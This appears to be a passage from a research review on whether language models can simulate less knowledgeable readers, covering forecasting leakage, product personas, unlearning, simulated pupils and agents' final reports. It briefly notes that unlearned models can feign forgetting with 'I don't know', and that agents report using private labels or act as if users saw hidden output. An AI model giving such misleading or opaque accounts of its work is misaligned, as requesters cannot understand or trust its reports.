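Few answers revealed later knowledge as clearly as the NATO one did. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the reasoning on the older questions contained no reference to anything after the date, but the gap remained. (GPT-4o checked the reasoning, and people agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 36.) The three models with special training in reasoning referred to later events slightly less often than the other six but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067. Without the request for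 reasoning, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.064.

Li and colleagues think that rewarding correct answers in training may teach a model to write reasoning that follows the instruction but still reaches the answer it memorized. They didn't test this, and they studied only three reasoning models, so the difference may also be that those three memorized more.

### Were the newer questions harder?

The gap might have nothing to do with memory if the newer questions were harder to forecast. People on Metaculus did almost equally well on the two sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, but they could read the news up to the day they answered. A model that used only what was known in 2022 would have to look further ahead for the newer questions, so it might do somewhat worse on them.

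Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ends around the turn of the year. On questions from the last three months of 2024, whose results DeepSeek might have remembered, it scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen answered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff. The comparison covers only two models, but question difficulty alone can't easily explain the pattern.

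### Direct questions and indirect ones

An instruction to ignore a fact works better when the question is about that fact. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on three kinds of question. When asked for direct facts, such as who is president, the models switched to the answer that fitted the pretended date 82.5% of the time. When asked for word meanings, they did so 70.0% of the time. For instance, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2010 should say that "TikTok" imitates the sound of a clock.

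They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the fact merely affected the answer. One such question gave the model a cutoff of 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place. Someone in 2018 would say 2020, because they couldn't know that a pandemic would delay the games by a year. Judging whether a paragraph about an HL7 feed makes sense to Tom is more like the Olympics question than the one about the president. Nobody asks the model what HL7 is, but its knowledge of HL7 affects how clear the paragraph seems.

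Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Li and colleagues tested a different kind of task, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. A model can work out 2020 from the four-year cycle of the games, but no rule determines how uncertain a forecaster should be.

Asking an ordinary model to reason can make it worse at disregarding what it learned in training. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4o's success on indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the model recalls relevant events from after the cutoff while it reasons. Success rose to 66.4% when the model first stated its cutoff in a sentence and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. *Too Smart for Its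 Own Good?*, a study of simulated schoolchildren, also found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce leakage, although more capable models generally leaked less.

### Products that nobody has heard of

Some market researchers use language models as survey respondents, with each persona prompt describing a different customer. If the persona has never heard of a product, the model should rate it as such a customer would. But nobody can mark that rating right or wrong, because "how likely are you to buy this?" has no correct answer.

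Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, solved this by pairing each of 178 obscure but real products with a made-up one that had a similar name. Psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". They generated 1,158 such names and threw out 697 because at least one model in the study claimed to recognise them.

Five GPT and Gemini models then played people with little knowledge of the subject and rated both names on a seven-point scale. In the main condition, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. The measure is a subtraction:

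contrast = rating of the real item − rating of its twin

If the model could set its knowledge aside, the contrast should be about zero. For the 88 items with a good record, it averaged +0.324 points. The contrast was positive in all five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins. The effect is modest compared with that of full knowledge, since expert personas who were free to use what they knew rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones.

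The personas' own statements did not reveal this. In a separate check, Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of a real item, then asked whether they knew it. The personas never said they did in 96 answers from each of two models.

For the 90 items with a bad record, the average contrast was +0.077, small enough to be due to chance. The results no longer look like success when the items are separated by type.

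| Type of item | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 |

The personas rated hazardous chemicals as less safe than their twins, but they were more willing to buy from a company with a bad record than from one that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues think this is because the questions differed. They suggest that asking how safe a chemical is around the home draws directly on what the model learned about its dangers, while asking whether someone would buy from a company doesn't draw directly on such knowledge, so it may matter more that the name belongs to a real company. This explanation is a guess, because they came up with it after seeing the results and the items differed as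 well as the questions.

Their arithmetic for household chemicals separates the two influences. Let F be the effect of the item being real, which is the same for good and bad items, and let S be the effect of its record, which raises the rating of a good item and lowers that of a bad one by the same amount. Then:

good-record contrast = F + S = +0.285

bad-record contrast = F − S = −0.565

For the chemicals, half the sum of the two lines gives the effect of being real, F = −0.140, and half their difference gives the effect of their records, S = +0.425. Their records therefore affected the ratings about three times as much as being real did. For the brands, F = +0.568 and S = −0.063, so being real accounted for nearly all of the effect. This split assumes that good and bad records have equally strong effects.

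The twins are imperfect, because a shopper who knows neither product might reasonably prefer "husk", an English word that suggests a plant, to "humb", which isn't a word. The made-up names also carried traces of the originals, since the models, without any persona, rated the twins of good items 0.79 points above the twins of bad ones. Some of the +0.324 may therefore come from sensible guesses about names. Lee and colleagues didn't collect ratings from people who had never heard of the products, so it is unknown how far the personas' ratings were from those of real customers.

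### Would a lay reader know this term?

If a writer asks whether Tom knows what HL7 is, a model may well answer correctly. But both experiments suggest that the simulated Tom can deny knowing the term and still find the paragraph around it clear. A list of terms that a model predicts Tom won't know is therefore useful to a writer, but the model's judgment that Tom would understand the whole note is much weaker evidence.

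What is familiar to a model is also a poor guide to what is familiar to a reader. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that models have learned far more facts and phrases than the average reader and can memorise some passages after seeing them only a few times. A phrase that most people have never seen may therefore be entirely predictable to a model.

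*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested whether two small models could tell if a term in a medical record was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right. Llama 3.1 8B got 58.8%, and a version with extra medical training got 53.1%.

Where the two models disagreed, Llama's errors almost always came from taking jargon for ordinary language, sometimes because the term was an everyday word with a special clinical meaning. Tom could make the same mistake with "the backup". The medical version almost always made the opposite mistake and called ordinary terms jargon, which isn't what the curse of knowledge would predict.

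The answer key may be partly to blame, however. Experts had marked the "ordinary" terms as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified them because their medical meaning was close to an everyday dictionary definition. For the readers the experts had in mind, the medical version may often have been right.

Asking a model for an estimate about people in general may work better than having it play one of them. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, had models rate how familiar English words are. The ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.8, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words identically. Further training on some of the human ratings raised this to 0.9. The models may have seen published ratings in training, and Conde and colleagues recommend checking such estimates against new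 human data. The result also concerns average familiarity with English words, so it doesn't show that a model can tell which terms a clinic receptionist has picked up at work.

### Models that never learned it

A model can't reveal what was never in its training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM only on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and four other models of this kind about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. For events after the cutoff, at most 0.1% of answers gave both the right year and correct information beyond what was in the question. Without the requirement for the right year, the figure was at most 0.9%.

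These models also recalled little about the periods covered in their training texts, so they had little to leak. By the strict standard, TypewriterLM answered 6.2% of the questions about earlier events correctly. Talkie-1930, which has nearly twice as many weights and a cutoff of 1930, answered 34.5% correctly and still leaked almost nothing, so it is the more convincing case.

This approach reduces general ability. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 65.9%. The test's modern wording explains part of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell to 54.0%.

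Some later knowledge still got into TypewriterLM's training data, including information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because libraries often date a journal by its first issue, so recent volumes of old journals passed the filter. Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce later knowledge, since the example answers usually come from modern people or modern models. Luo and colleagues allowed only example answers whose words came from a passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

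Other researchers have used more recent cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of 12 small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, which perform about as well as other models of their size. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues built chat models the same way for financial forecasting. They treat the models' accuracy as a lower bound on how predictable events were.

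*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a modern model prompted to imitate old writing produced plausible results in fewer than two thirds of cases. It concluded that only training on texts from the period guarantees freedom from anachronism. Prompted models have since improved. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 writes as if in 1884, a model that estimates the dates of texts is usually off by no more than four years. But GPT-6 exaggerates the period, using "thee" and "thou" too often and making women improbably pious. A model simulating a layperson could exaggerate in a similar way, by stumbling over every technical word, including those that most laypeople know.

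A cutoff date wouldn't produce Tom in any case. HL7 dates from the 1980s, so a cutoff early enough to exclude it would also exclude online booking.

### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without affecting the rest. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used it to turn Mistral 7B into a beginner Python programmer. They retrained the model on up to 903 questions with plausible wrong answers in place of the right ones. At the stronger settings, its accuracy on other questions about the same topics fell from about 85% to below 50%. Teaching it again restored some of what it had lost.

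A model that has undergone unlearning may not resemble a real beginner. In one example, the model fluently explained that a Python keyword hides error messages for security reasons, when the keyword actually links one error to another. A beginner might have said they didn't know. Song and colleagues report that unlearning gave more novice-like answers than prompting did, but they list a comparison with prompting as future work. They also didn't compare the model with human beginners.

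Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model's weights as they are. They train one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep, then use the difference between the two to correct the large model each time it chooses a word:

corrected score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

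The method corrects the score of each possible next word, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the forget model strongly expects a particular company's name and the keep model doesn't, the name's score goes down. If both expect a word equally, its score stays the same. This made Gemma 3 27B much less likely to name company takeovers that it had memorised, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. The method can fail when the small models format their answers differently from the large one, because the difference between the small models then reflects formatting.

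Training a model to say "I don't know" is easier than making it forget, but *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) calls that answer a superficial and misleading sign of forgetting. Some other methods made models choose "I don't know" more often but damaged their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. A retrained model that denies knowing something therefore needs the same scrutiny as Lee and colleagues' personas.

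Li and colleagues tested only prompts, so it is unknown whether unlearning would work better than an instruction on the forecasting questions. To create Tom by unlearning, someone would also have to list what he doesn't know and anything the model could infer it from, while preserving everything he has learned from running front desks. Anyone with that list could use it to correct the note directly.

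## Can a model predict what less able readers find hard?

Some readers, like Tom with the Leeds error log, lack a skill rather than a fact. To explain the log to him, a model has to predict which steps he would find hard. Researchers mostly study this kind of prediction with exam questions, because exam boards know how many people got each one right.

Models estimate difficulty poorly when asked directly, and telling a model to act like a weak pupil often barely lowers its score. Simulating a whole class, limiting what the simulated reader remembers and training on real pupils' answers can all help, but none reliably reproduces the particular mistakes people make.

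### Estimating the difficulty of exam questions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, showed 21 models questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and asked how hard each question was. The true difficulty came from real test-takers. For the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students had tried each of the 667 questions. The 793 Cambridge English reading questions had difficulty scores from 0 to 100, and the SAT questions were labelled easy, medium or hard.

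The Cambridge scores come from item response theory, a standard way of estimating people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Its simplest version is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If their ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

The table gives rank correlations with the true difficulty, where 0 means no relationship. For the "models' own errors" column, Li and colleagues measured how hard each question was for the 21 models as a group. The last column covers the third of the questions that people found hardest and gives the share that at least about 90% of the models answered correctly.

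| Exam | Average model's estimate | Best model's estimate | Models' own errors | Hard for people, easy for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

GPT-4.1 had the best average across the four exams, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The more advanced models generally underestimated how hard the questions were, and they agreed with each other more than with the students.

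Li and colleagues conclude that the models' own errors are an even worse guide to what people find hard than the models' estimates of difficulty. Their figures suggest that the two are about equally poor guides for the average model, though the best models' estimates are clearly better. On the medical exam, the models made too few errors for those errors to show much about students. The difficulty ratings also barely predicted which questions the models themselves got wrong. A model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

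Li and colleagues also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students, without describing what such students can do. This typically changed the models' exam scores by less than a percentage point. GPT-4.1 even scored slightly higher on the medical exam as a weak student (90.6% instead of 89.5%).

The same prompts had inconsistent effects on difficulty estimates, but averaging the estimates across all the prompts raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think that averaging cancelled out noise and that the models weren't simulating students. Combining different models helped only while the added models were good. On SAT maths, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models, but adding weaker models then lowered it.

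### Simulating a whole class

A model may predict difficulty better by answering questions in the role of many different pupils than by estimating the difficulty directly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice maths questions from a US national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. For each question, it simulated a class of 300: 75 pupils below the basic level, 105 at the basic level, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. Each prompt described what pupils at that level can do. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly was the predicted share for real pupils.

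Three Gemma models combined gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. These may be slightly too high, because Acquaye and colleagues chose the models that had done best on the same questions. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the correlations were close to zero. GPT-4o reached at most 0.15, although its direct estimates for SAT maths had reached 0.55 in Li and colleagues' study, so a model that does well on one exam may do poorly on another.

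The questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Acquaye and colleagues reply that if a model had memorised pupils' results, it should have done well when asked for them directly. Small details of the prompt also affected the results. When one Gemma model simulated a class of 50, giving the pupils varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. The names may have made the answers more varied or triggered stereotypes about who is good at maths.

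The simulated classes were much worse at predicting which mistake pupils would make. Their most popular wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31% to 47% of the questions. Acquaye and colleagues put chance at 20% to 25%, but that counts the correct answer as an option. Among the wrong answers alone, chance is 25% to 33%, so the weakest models may have done no better than chance. A writer often needs to predict the specific mistake, such as that some readers will take "the backup" to mean saved data, because this is more useful than knowing only that they will misunderstand it.

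### Fifth-graders who rarely make mistakes

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with real ones on reading tests from Norway. They collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6, who read short texts and answered questions about them. They split the pupils by class into two halves, used one half as the target for the simulations, and compared the other half with it to see how closely two groups of real pupils match.

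The target group got 68.7% of the questions right and the other group 66.1%. Six models, told to respond to the same questions as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Balog and Bakken tried translating the whole prompt into Norwegian for two models, and it made almost no difference.

An average can hide a lot, so they also compared how the individual scores were spread, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Imagine equal numbers of real and simulated pupils. You see one person's score and have to say which group they belong to. The divergence measures how much the score helps you. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the formula is:

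JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For example, if half of the real pupils score above 70%, while every simulated pupil does, the divergence between the two score distributions, split at 70%, is 0.31.

The divergence between the two groups of real pupils was 0.006. The models' divergences from the target group ranged from 0.634 to 0.773, all worse than random guessing, at 0.518. Guessers got 37.8% right on average, but each pupil answered only about 30 questions, so luck spread the guessers' scores out and many overlapped with those of weaker pupils. The models' scores clustered near 100%.

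Guessing also predicted which questions were hard better than the models did. Its correlation with the pupils' success rates was 0.41, compared with 0.24 to 0.33 for the models. The question format probably explains this. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks every correct box in a list, and pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest.

### A simulator with a limited memory

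Balog and Bakken's remedy limits how much of the text the model can use. It has two steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a few short statements of fact from it, without answering anything.
2. The program removes the text, and the model answers the question from the statements alone.

In one version, the model reads the text once and keeps up to four statements for all the questions. In the other, it sees each question first and searches the text for up to two relevant statements. Balog and Bakken took these limits from research on working memory, which suggests that adults can hold about four items at a time and children perhaps fewer.

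Reading once brought the average score to within 3 to 13 percentage points of the pupils', depending on the model, and cut the divergence to between 0.086 and 0.188. Searching for each question left the divergence much higher, at 0.418 to 0.668, but better predicted which questions were hard.

Balog and Bakken then tried simpler ways to lower two models' scores. When told to get only about two thirds of the questions right, Llama-3.3-70B performed almost as before, while Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite mostly complied. Randomly turning correct answers into wrong ones until the average matched gave divergences of 0.102 and 0.093, nearly as good as the 0.093 and 0.086 from reading once. Much of the improvement in the spread of scores may therefore come from making more mistakes. But random changes can't show which questions are hard, and their rank correlation with the pupils' results was below 0.1,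 compared with about 0.3 for reading once.

Even with limited memory, the simulator is poor at predicting how hard individual questions are. The search version's correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and only four of the six models did better than random guessing, which scored 0.41, all by small margins. By comparison, the correlation between the two groups of real pupils was 0.895.

Another test suggests that the amount of information matters more than which information is kept. When the model listed 12 statements and a program kept four at random, the results were about as good as when the model kept the four it selected as most important. But a capable model still wrote every statement, whereas a real ten-year-old might remember a trivial detail, miss the point or misunderstand a sentence. Balog and Bakken say their simulator doesn't reproduce such errors.

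The method thus treats a lack of skill as a lack of information. It might reveal that a note requires Tom to remember too many things at once. It would probably fail to flag "HL7 feed", because the model can interpret the term when it writes its statements and may replace it with a clearer one.

### Misconceptions

Many mistakes follow a rule. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 38 is 26 and that 71 − 45 is 34. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) distinguishes these systematic, persistent misconceptions from answers that happen to be wrong. A model that gives a plausible wrong answer may not have reproduced the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning affects how the child responds to the next explanation.

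Simulated pupils often fail to stick to their assigned misconceptions in conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils. All 130 contained at least one reply that didn't fit the pupil's assigned knowledge. In 66.9% of these slips in the subtraction task, the pupil showed knowledge or skill it wasn't supposed to have.

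Xu and colleagues then replayed cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge. In subtraction, it did so again 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given some form of the earlier conversation. In a science task, the rate rose from 21.6% to between 33% and 47%. Since the model had already failed in all of these cases, the rates don't measure how often it fails overall. But they suggest that testing a simulated reader with single questions can make it look more reliable than it is.

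Part of the difficulty may come from training models to be helpful assistants. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that base models, which are trained to continue text but not to be assistants, are better at imitating people. They say base models reproduce many typical human errors and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do. They make this observation in their discussion and give no measurements for it.

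One proposal is to add a second model as a supervisor. The supervisor estimates the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact or method, and accepts the base model's answer with that probability. If 30% of receptionists know what an HL7 feed is, the supervisor should let the simulated receptionist use that knowledge 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, the base model has to answer again without it.

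Kang and colleagues have tested a supervisor only for choosing realistic conversational replies. For knowledge, the proposal requires the supervisor to estimate what other people know and the base model to follow an instruction to disregard something it learned in training. Both tasks have been difficult for models. Still, using a probability would prevent every simulated receptionist from having identical knowledge.

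### Training on real answers

Other researchers train models on records of what students did. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on records from 100 to 200 students in a subject, which taught it common mistakes. They then made a copy for each of 60 other students and trained it on that student's records. Instead of training GPT-5.4, they put information about each student in its prompt.

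| Subject | What counts as a match | GPT-5.4 | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The player's actual move | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| English as a second language | The learner's pattern of errors | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Maths | The answer the student chose | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The trained model did better than GPT-5.4 in all three subjects, but by a large margin only in chess. GPT-5.4 may just be bad at predicting chess moves, since an older program built to predict them scored 0.45 when given only the players' ratings. In maths, the trained model finished only just ahead of GPT-5.4, but training on the records had improved its score considerably, from 0.49. The maths comparison covered only 15 students.

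Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulated student corrected a mistake after an explanation. In maths, their model did so 92% of the time and GPT-5.4 71%. But a simulated student scores higher by reaching the correct answer, even if the real student would not have reached it. A writer who tested an explanation on such a simulator could therefore be told that it was clear when the real reader would not have understood it.

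Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, found that a model trained on students' answers didn't always answer at the ability level given in its prompt. They added a second stage of training that used pairs of real answers to the same question and taught the model to prefer the one whose score better suited a student of that ability. This method predicted the difficulty of unseen reading and programming questions better than the other methods they tested.

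An older study found more limited benefits from training. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, trained three small models on people's answers, then compared how difficult new questions were for the models and for people. Training beat the best prompt at predicting which words toddlers can say, but not at predicting difficulty in school maths or for adults learning Spanish. In maths, question difficulty under the best prompt had a correlation of 0.58 with difficulty for pupils, while the correlation between different groups of pupils was 0.93.

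### Do stronger models simulate weaker readers worse?

Several of these studies found that stronger models did worse. In the Norwegian test, the fifth-graders simulated by GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and those simulated by GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8%, so the stronger model was further from real pupils. In the study of simulated maths classes, the three Gemma models that simulated pupils best answered only 72% to 83% of the questions correctly themselves, while Llama-3.3-70B answered 92% correctly and simulated pupils relatively poorly. He-Yueya and colleagues also found that smaller models often did better.

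There are too many exceptions to say that weaker models are generally better at simulating less able readers. Llama-3-8B was worse than Qwen3-4B at both the maths questions and simulating pupils. Llama-70B predicted toddlers' vocabulary better than a smaller Llama model did. Very weak models were useless at estimating exam difficulty, with Llama2-7B averaging 0.04 and GPT-4o 0.40. When Xu and colleagues gave models a detailed description of what a pupil knew, the more capable models generally followed it better.

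The effect of capability probably depends on where the simulated reader's mistakes come from. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes of its own for the simulation to use, but it may be better at following a prompt that describes which mistakes to make. This would explain why vague instructions such as "act like a fifth-grader" work so badly with the best models.

The other common explanation is that prompting fails because the model has no data on real readers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give models example answers or train them on students' records, so their results don't show what models could do with either. The small model's results in *StudentSim* support this explanation, particularly in chess, where GPT-5.4 did badly even with each player's recent history in its prompt. But Acquaye and colleagues predicted difficulty well using only general descriptions of ability,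 and He-Yueya and colleagues saw no improvement from real data in two of their three subjects.

Yang et al. and He-Yueya et al. trained only small models, so their results can't show whether a leading model's greater ability would help or hurt after such training. Training a small model and a leading one on the same pupils' answers would test this directly.

No one has many records of how Tom understands handover notes, and a few probably wouldn't be enough. In the chess experiments, performance fell when Yang and colleagues replaced records from many players with repeated records from one. Answers from many office workers who had read similar notes might therefore be a better starting point than a few from Tom.

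## Can people use reports from agents whose work they have not seen?

In the tests so far, models mostly predict what someone would think or get wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested what models write, using agents that carry out long tasks and then report to the person who requested the work. That person often reads only the final message. Jiang and colleagues found that 54% of these messages failed, mostly because they used names that only the agent had seen. A list of requirements reduced the failures modestly, and a rewrite by a second model seemed to reduce them further.

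### What the requester has seen

In one test, the requester wanted a small language model to answer questions about long documents nearly as well as a large one, and asked for a survey of the field and a few possible directions. Claude Opus 5 made 41 tool calls to search a literature index, read ten papers, run 22 simulated studies and save some notes. In its reply, it mentioned that the system had ignored "reader_size: 70B", that one result matched a weakness described in "R07", and that another refined "R09".

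The requester had never seen any of these names. R07 and R09 were the index's labels for two of the papers, and "reader_size: 70B" was a setting in the agent's notes.

In these tests, the requester's context, R, contains the requester's own messages, the files they provided and the agent's earlier replies. Jiang and colleagues use "private context" for everything else the agent produced or received while working, such as tool outputs, notes and memory from earlier sessions. The label "R07" is an information gap because neither the reply nor R identifies the paper it refers to. There would be no gap if the requester had supplied a reading list that gave the paper that label.

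The idea of an information gap adapts earlier work on sentences that people read out of context, for example in search results. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense alone and keeps its meaning. "She won it again in 1911" might become "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911". They trained models on Wikipedia sentences that people had rewritten this way. *Get the gist?* (2023) used language models to do the task from a few examples, and pointed out that it differs from summarising because a sentence in a summary may still depend on its context.

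Choi and colleagues assume a reader who has seen only the sentence, so R is empty. A requester has seen more, including their own files, so a reply that explained those files would waste their time.

### A reader that has to quote its answers

The reader model from the first section lists its questions about a text and must quote an answer to each. Here its prompt describes it as the requester, who has a professional background in the field. A program adds a question for every identifier that appears in both the reply and the private context but not in R. It also removes questions about file names, because the requester can open the files. A reply fails if any question has no quoted answer, if the reply is in the wrong language, or if it doesn't answer the requester's latest message.

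The quotation rule limits how much the reader can rely on what it learned in training. One reply mentioned a "CUPED adjustment", a statistical method used in comparing two versions of a product. The reader, Gemini 3 Flash, may well know what CUPED stands for, but it can't use that knowledge to answer its own question about the term. However, the rule only applies once the reader has asked the question, and whether it asks still depends on its judgement of which terms are common in the field.

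To validate the reader, Jiang and colleagues had five people with research backgrounds judge 300 replies. These annotators saw only what the requester would have seen. The reader agreed with the majority on 82% of the replies. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reader and the majority each failed about two thirds of the replies, so they would agree on about 55% by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.27 / 0.45, or 0.60. Agreement among the five annotators was 0.63 on a version of kappa for several people. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the other four is more informative. This gave values from 0.57 to 0.68, so the reader agreed with the majority about as well as a single annotator did.

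The reader was slightly stricter than the annotators. It failed 171 of the 191 replies that the majority failed, and 34 of the 109 that the majority passed. In about two thirds of those 34, at least one annotator had also failed the reply. Annotators spent a median of 85 seconds on replies that the majority failed and 50 seconds on replies that it passed.

In this validation, the annotators marked the words that stopped them, but nobody tested whether they had understood the rest correctly. Both the annotators and the model could therefore miss a phrase like "the backup."

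### How often replies fail

Eight models each worked on four projects, two in research and two in business. A script played the requester and sent 15 messages per project over three sessions, which gave 60 replies per model and 480 in total. The agent's instructions didn't mention who would read the replies. The table shows how many replies failed. A tool turn is a message in which the agent calls at least one tool.

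| Model | Median tool turns before a reply | All replies | No tool turns | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 30% | 20% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 48% | 39% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 56% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1 | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 52% | 43% | 68% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1 | 53% | 43% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 82% | 67% | 89% |
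| All | 2 | 54% | 48% | 70% |

Replies after long tool use failed most often, at 70% (bottom row). This is partly because the models that used tools most, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had high failure rates anyway. But six of the eight models also failed more often after long tool use. Replies after one or two tool turns failed 40% of the time, less often than replies after none, so the failure rate doesn't rise steadily with tool use.

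Length doesn't explain the difference between the best and worst models. The median reply was about 2,550 characters for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,650 for Claude Opus 5.

Of the 258 failed replies, 222 had at least one information gap, 73 didn't answer the request and 17 were in the wrong language, with some failing in more than one way. In 128 of the 222, the first gap came in the first third of the reply, so the requester would get stuck before reaching most of the results.

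### The agent's working vocabulary

Jiang and colleagues sorted the gaps into four kinds. The percentages are shares of the failed replies, and a reply can contain several kinds.

| Kind of gap | Example | Failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to something the requester hasn't seen | "R03" | 46.1% |
| Label that the agent made up | "crn_hierbm25_L" | 42.2% |
| Established term without an explanation | "CUPED adjustment" | 23.6% |
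| Missing background | A comparison of 80.2 and 76.0 that leaves out the sample size | 1.6% |

The first two kinds come from context knowledge and the third from trained-in knowledge, so most of the trouble here came from the context. That is partly because the simulated reader is a requester who knows the field. Someone like Tom would be confused by many more established terms.

Jiang and colleagues searched the agents' contexts for the first appearance of each of the 198 made-up labels. Just over half first appeared in something the agent had written before the reply: 24% in its files, 6% in its instructions to tools, and 23% in notes from an earlier session that the software had loaded as memory. An agent names its experiments to keep track of them, but the names stop being useful when it has to report to someone else. Notes preserve the names, so a label from Monday's session can appear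 unexplained in Wednesday's reply.

None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained a made-up label, compared with 65% of Claude Opus 5's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents can do the work without using such labels in their replies. The comparison slightly favors Sol, because Opus 5 typically did more work before replying and so had more to name.

The companies that make these models describe the same habit. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls the model can refer to thinking the user never saw, and suggests instructing it to drop the vocabulary it built up while working or introduce it again. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says the next version writes little unexplained jargon, although its sentences can be long and dense. The problem hasn't disappeared from newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry shorthand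 from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer.

Sometimes a model also acts as if the user can see things they can't. Anthropic says that if an application hides command output, Claude Fable 5.1 may run a command to "show" the user something that never reaches their screen. Anthropic suggests adding a note after each hidden output saying that only the model can see that output.

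Models assumed common ground even before they worked as agents. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had models write turns in existing dialogues and compared these with people's turns. The models used fewer grounding acts, such as asking what the other person meant or acknowledging that they had understood. Training on human preferences made these acts even rarer, perhaps because people comparing two answers tend to prefer the more direct one.

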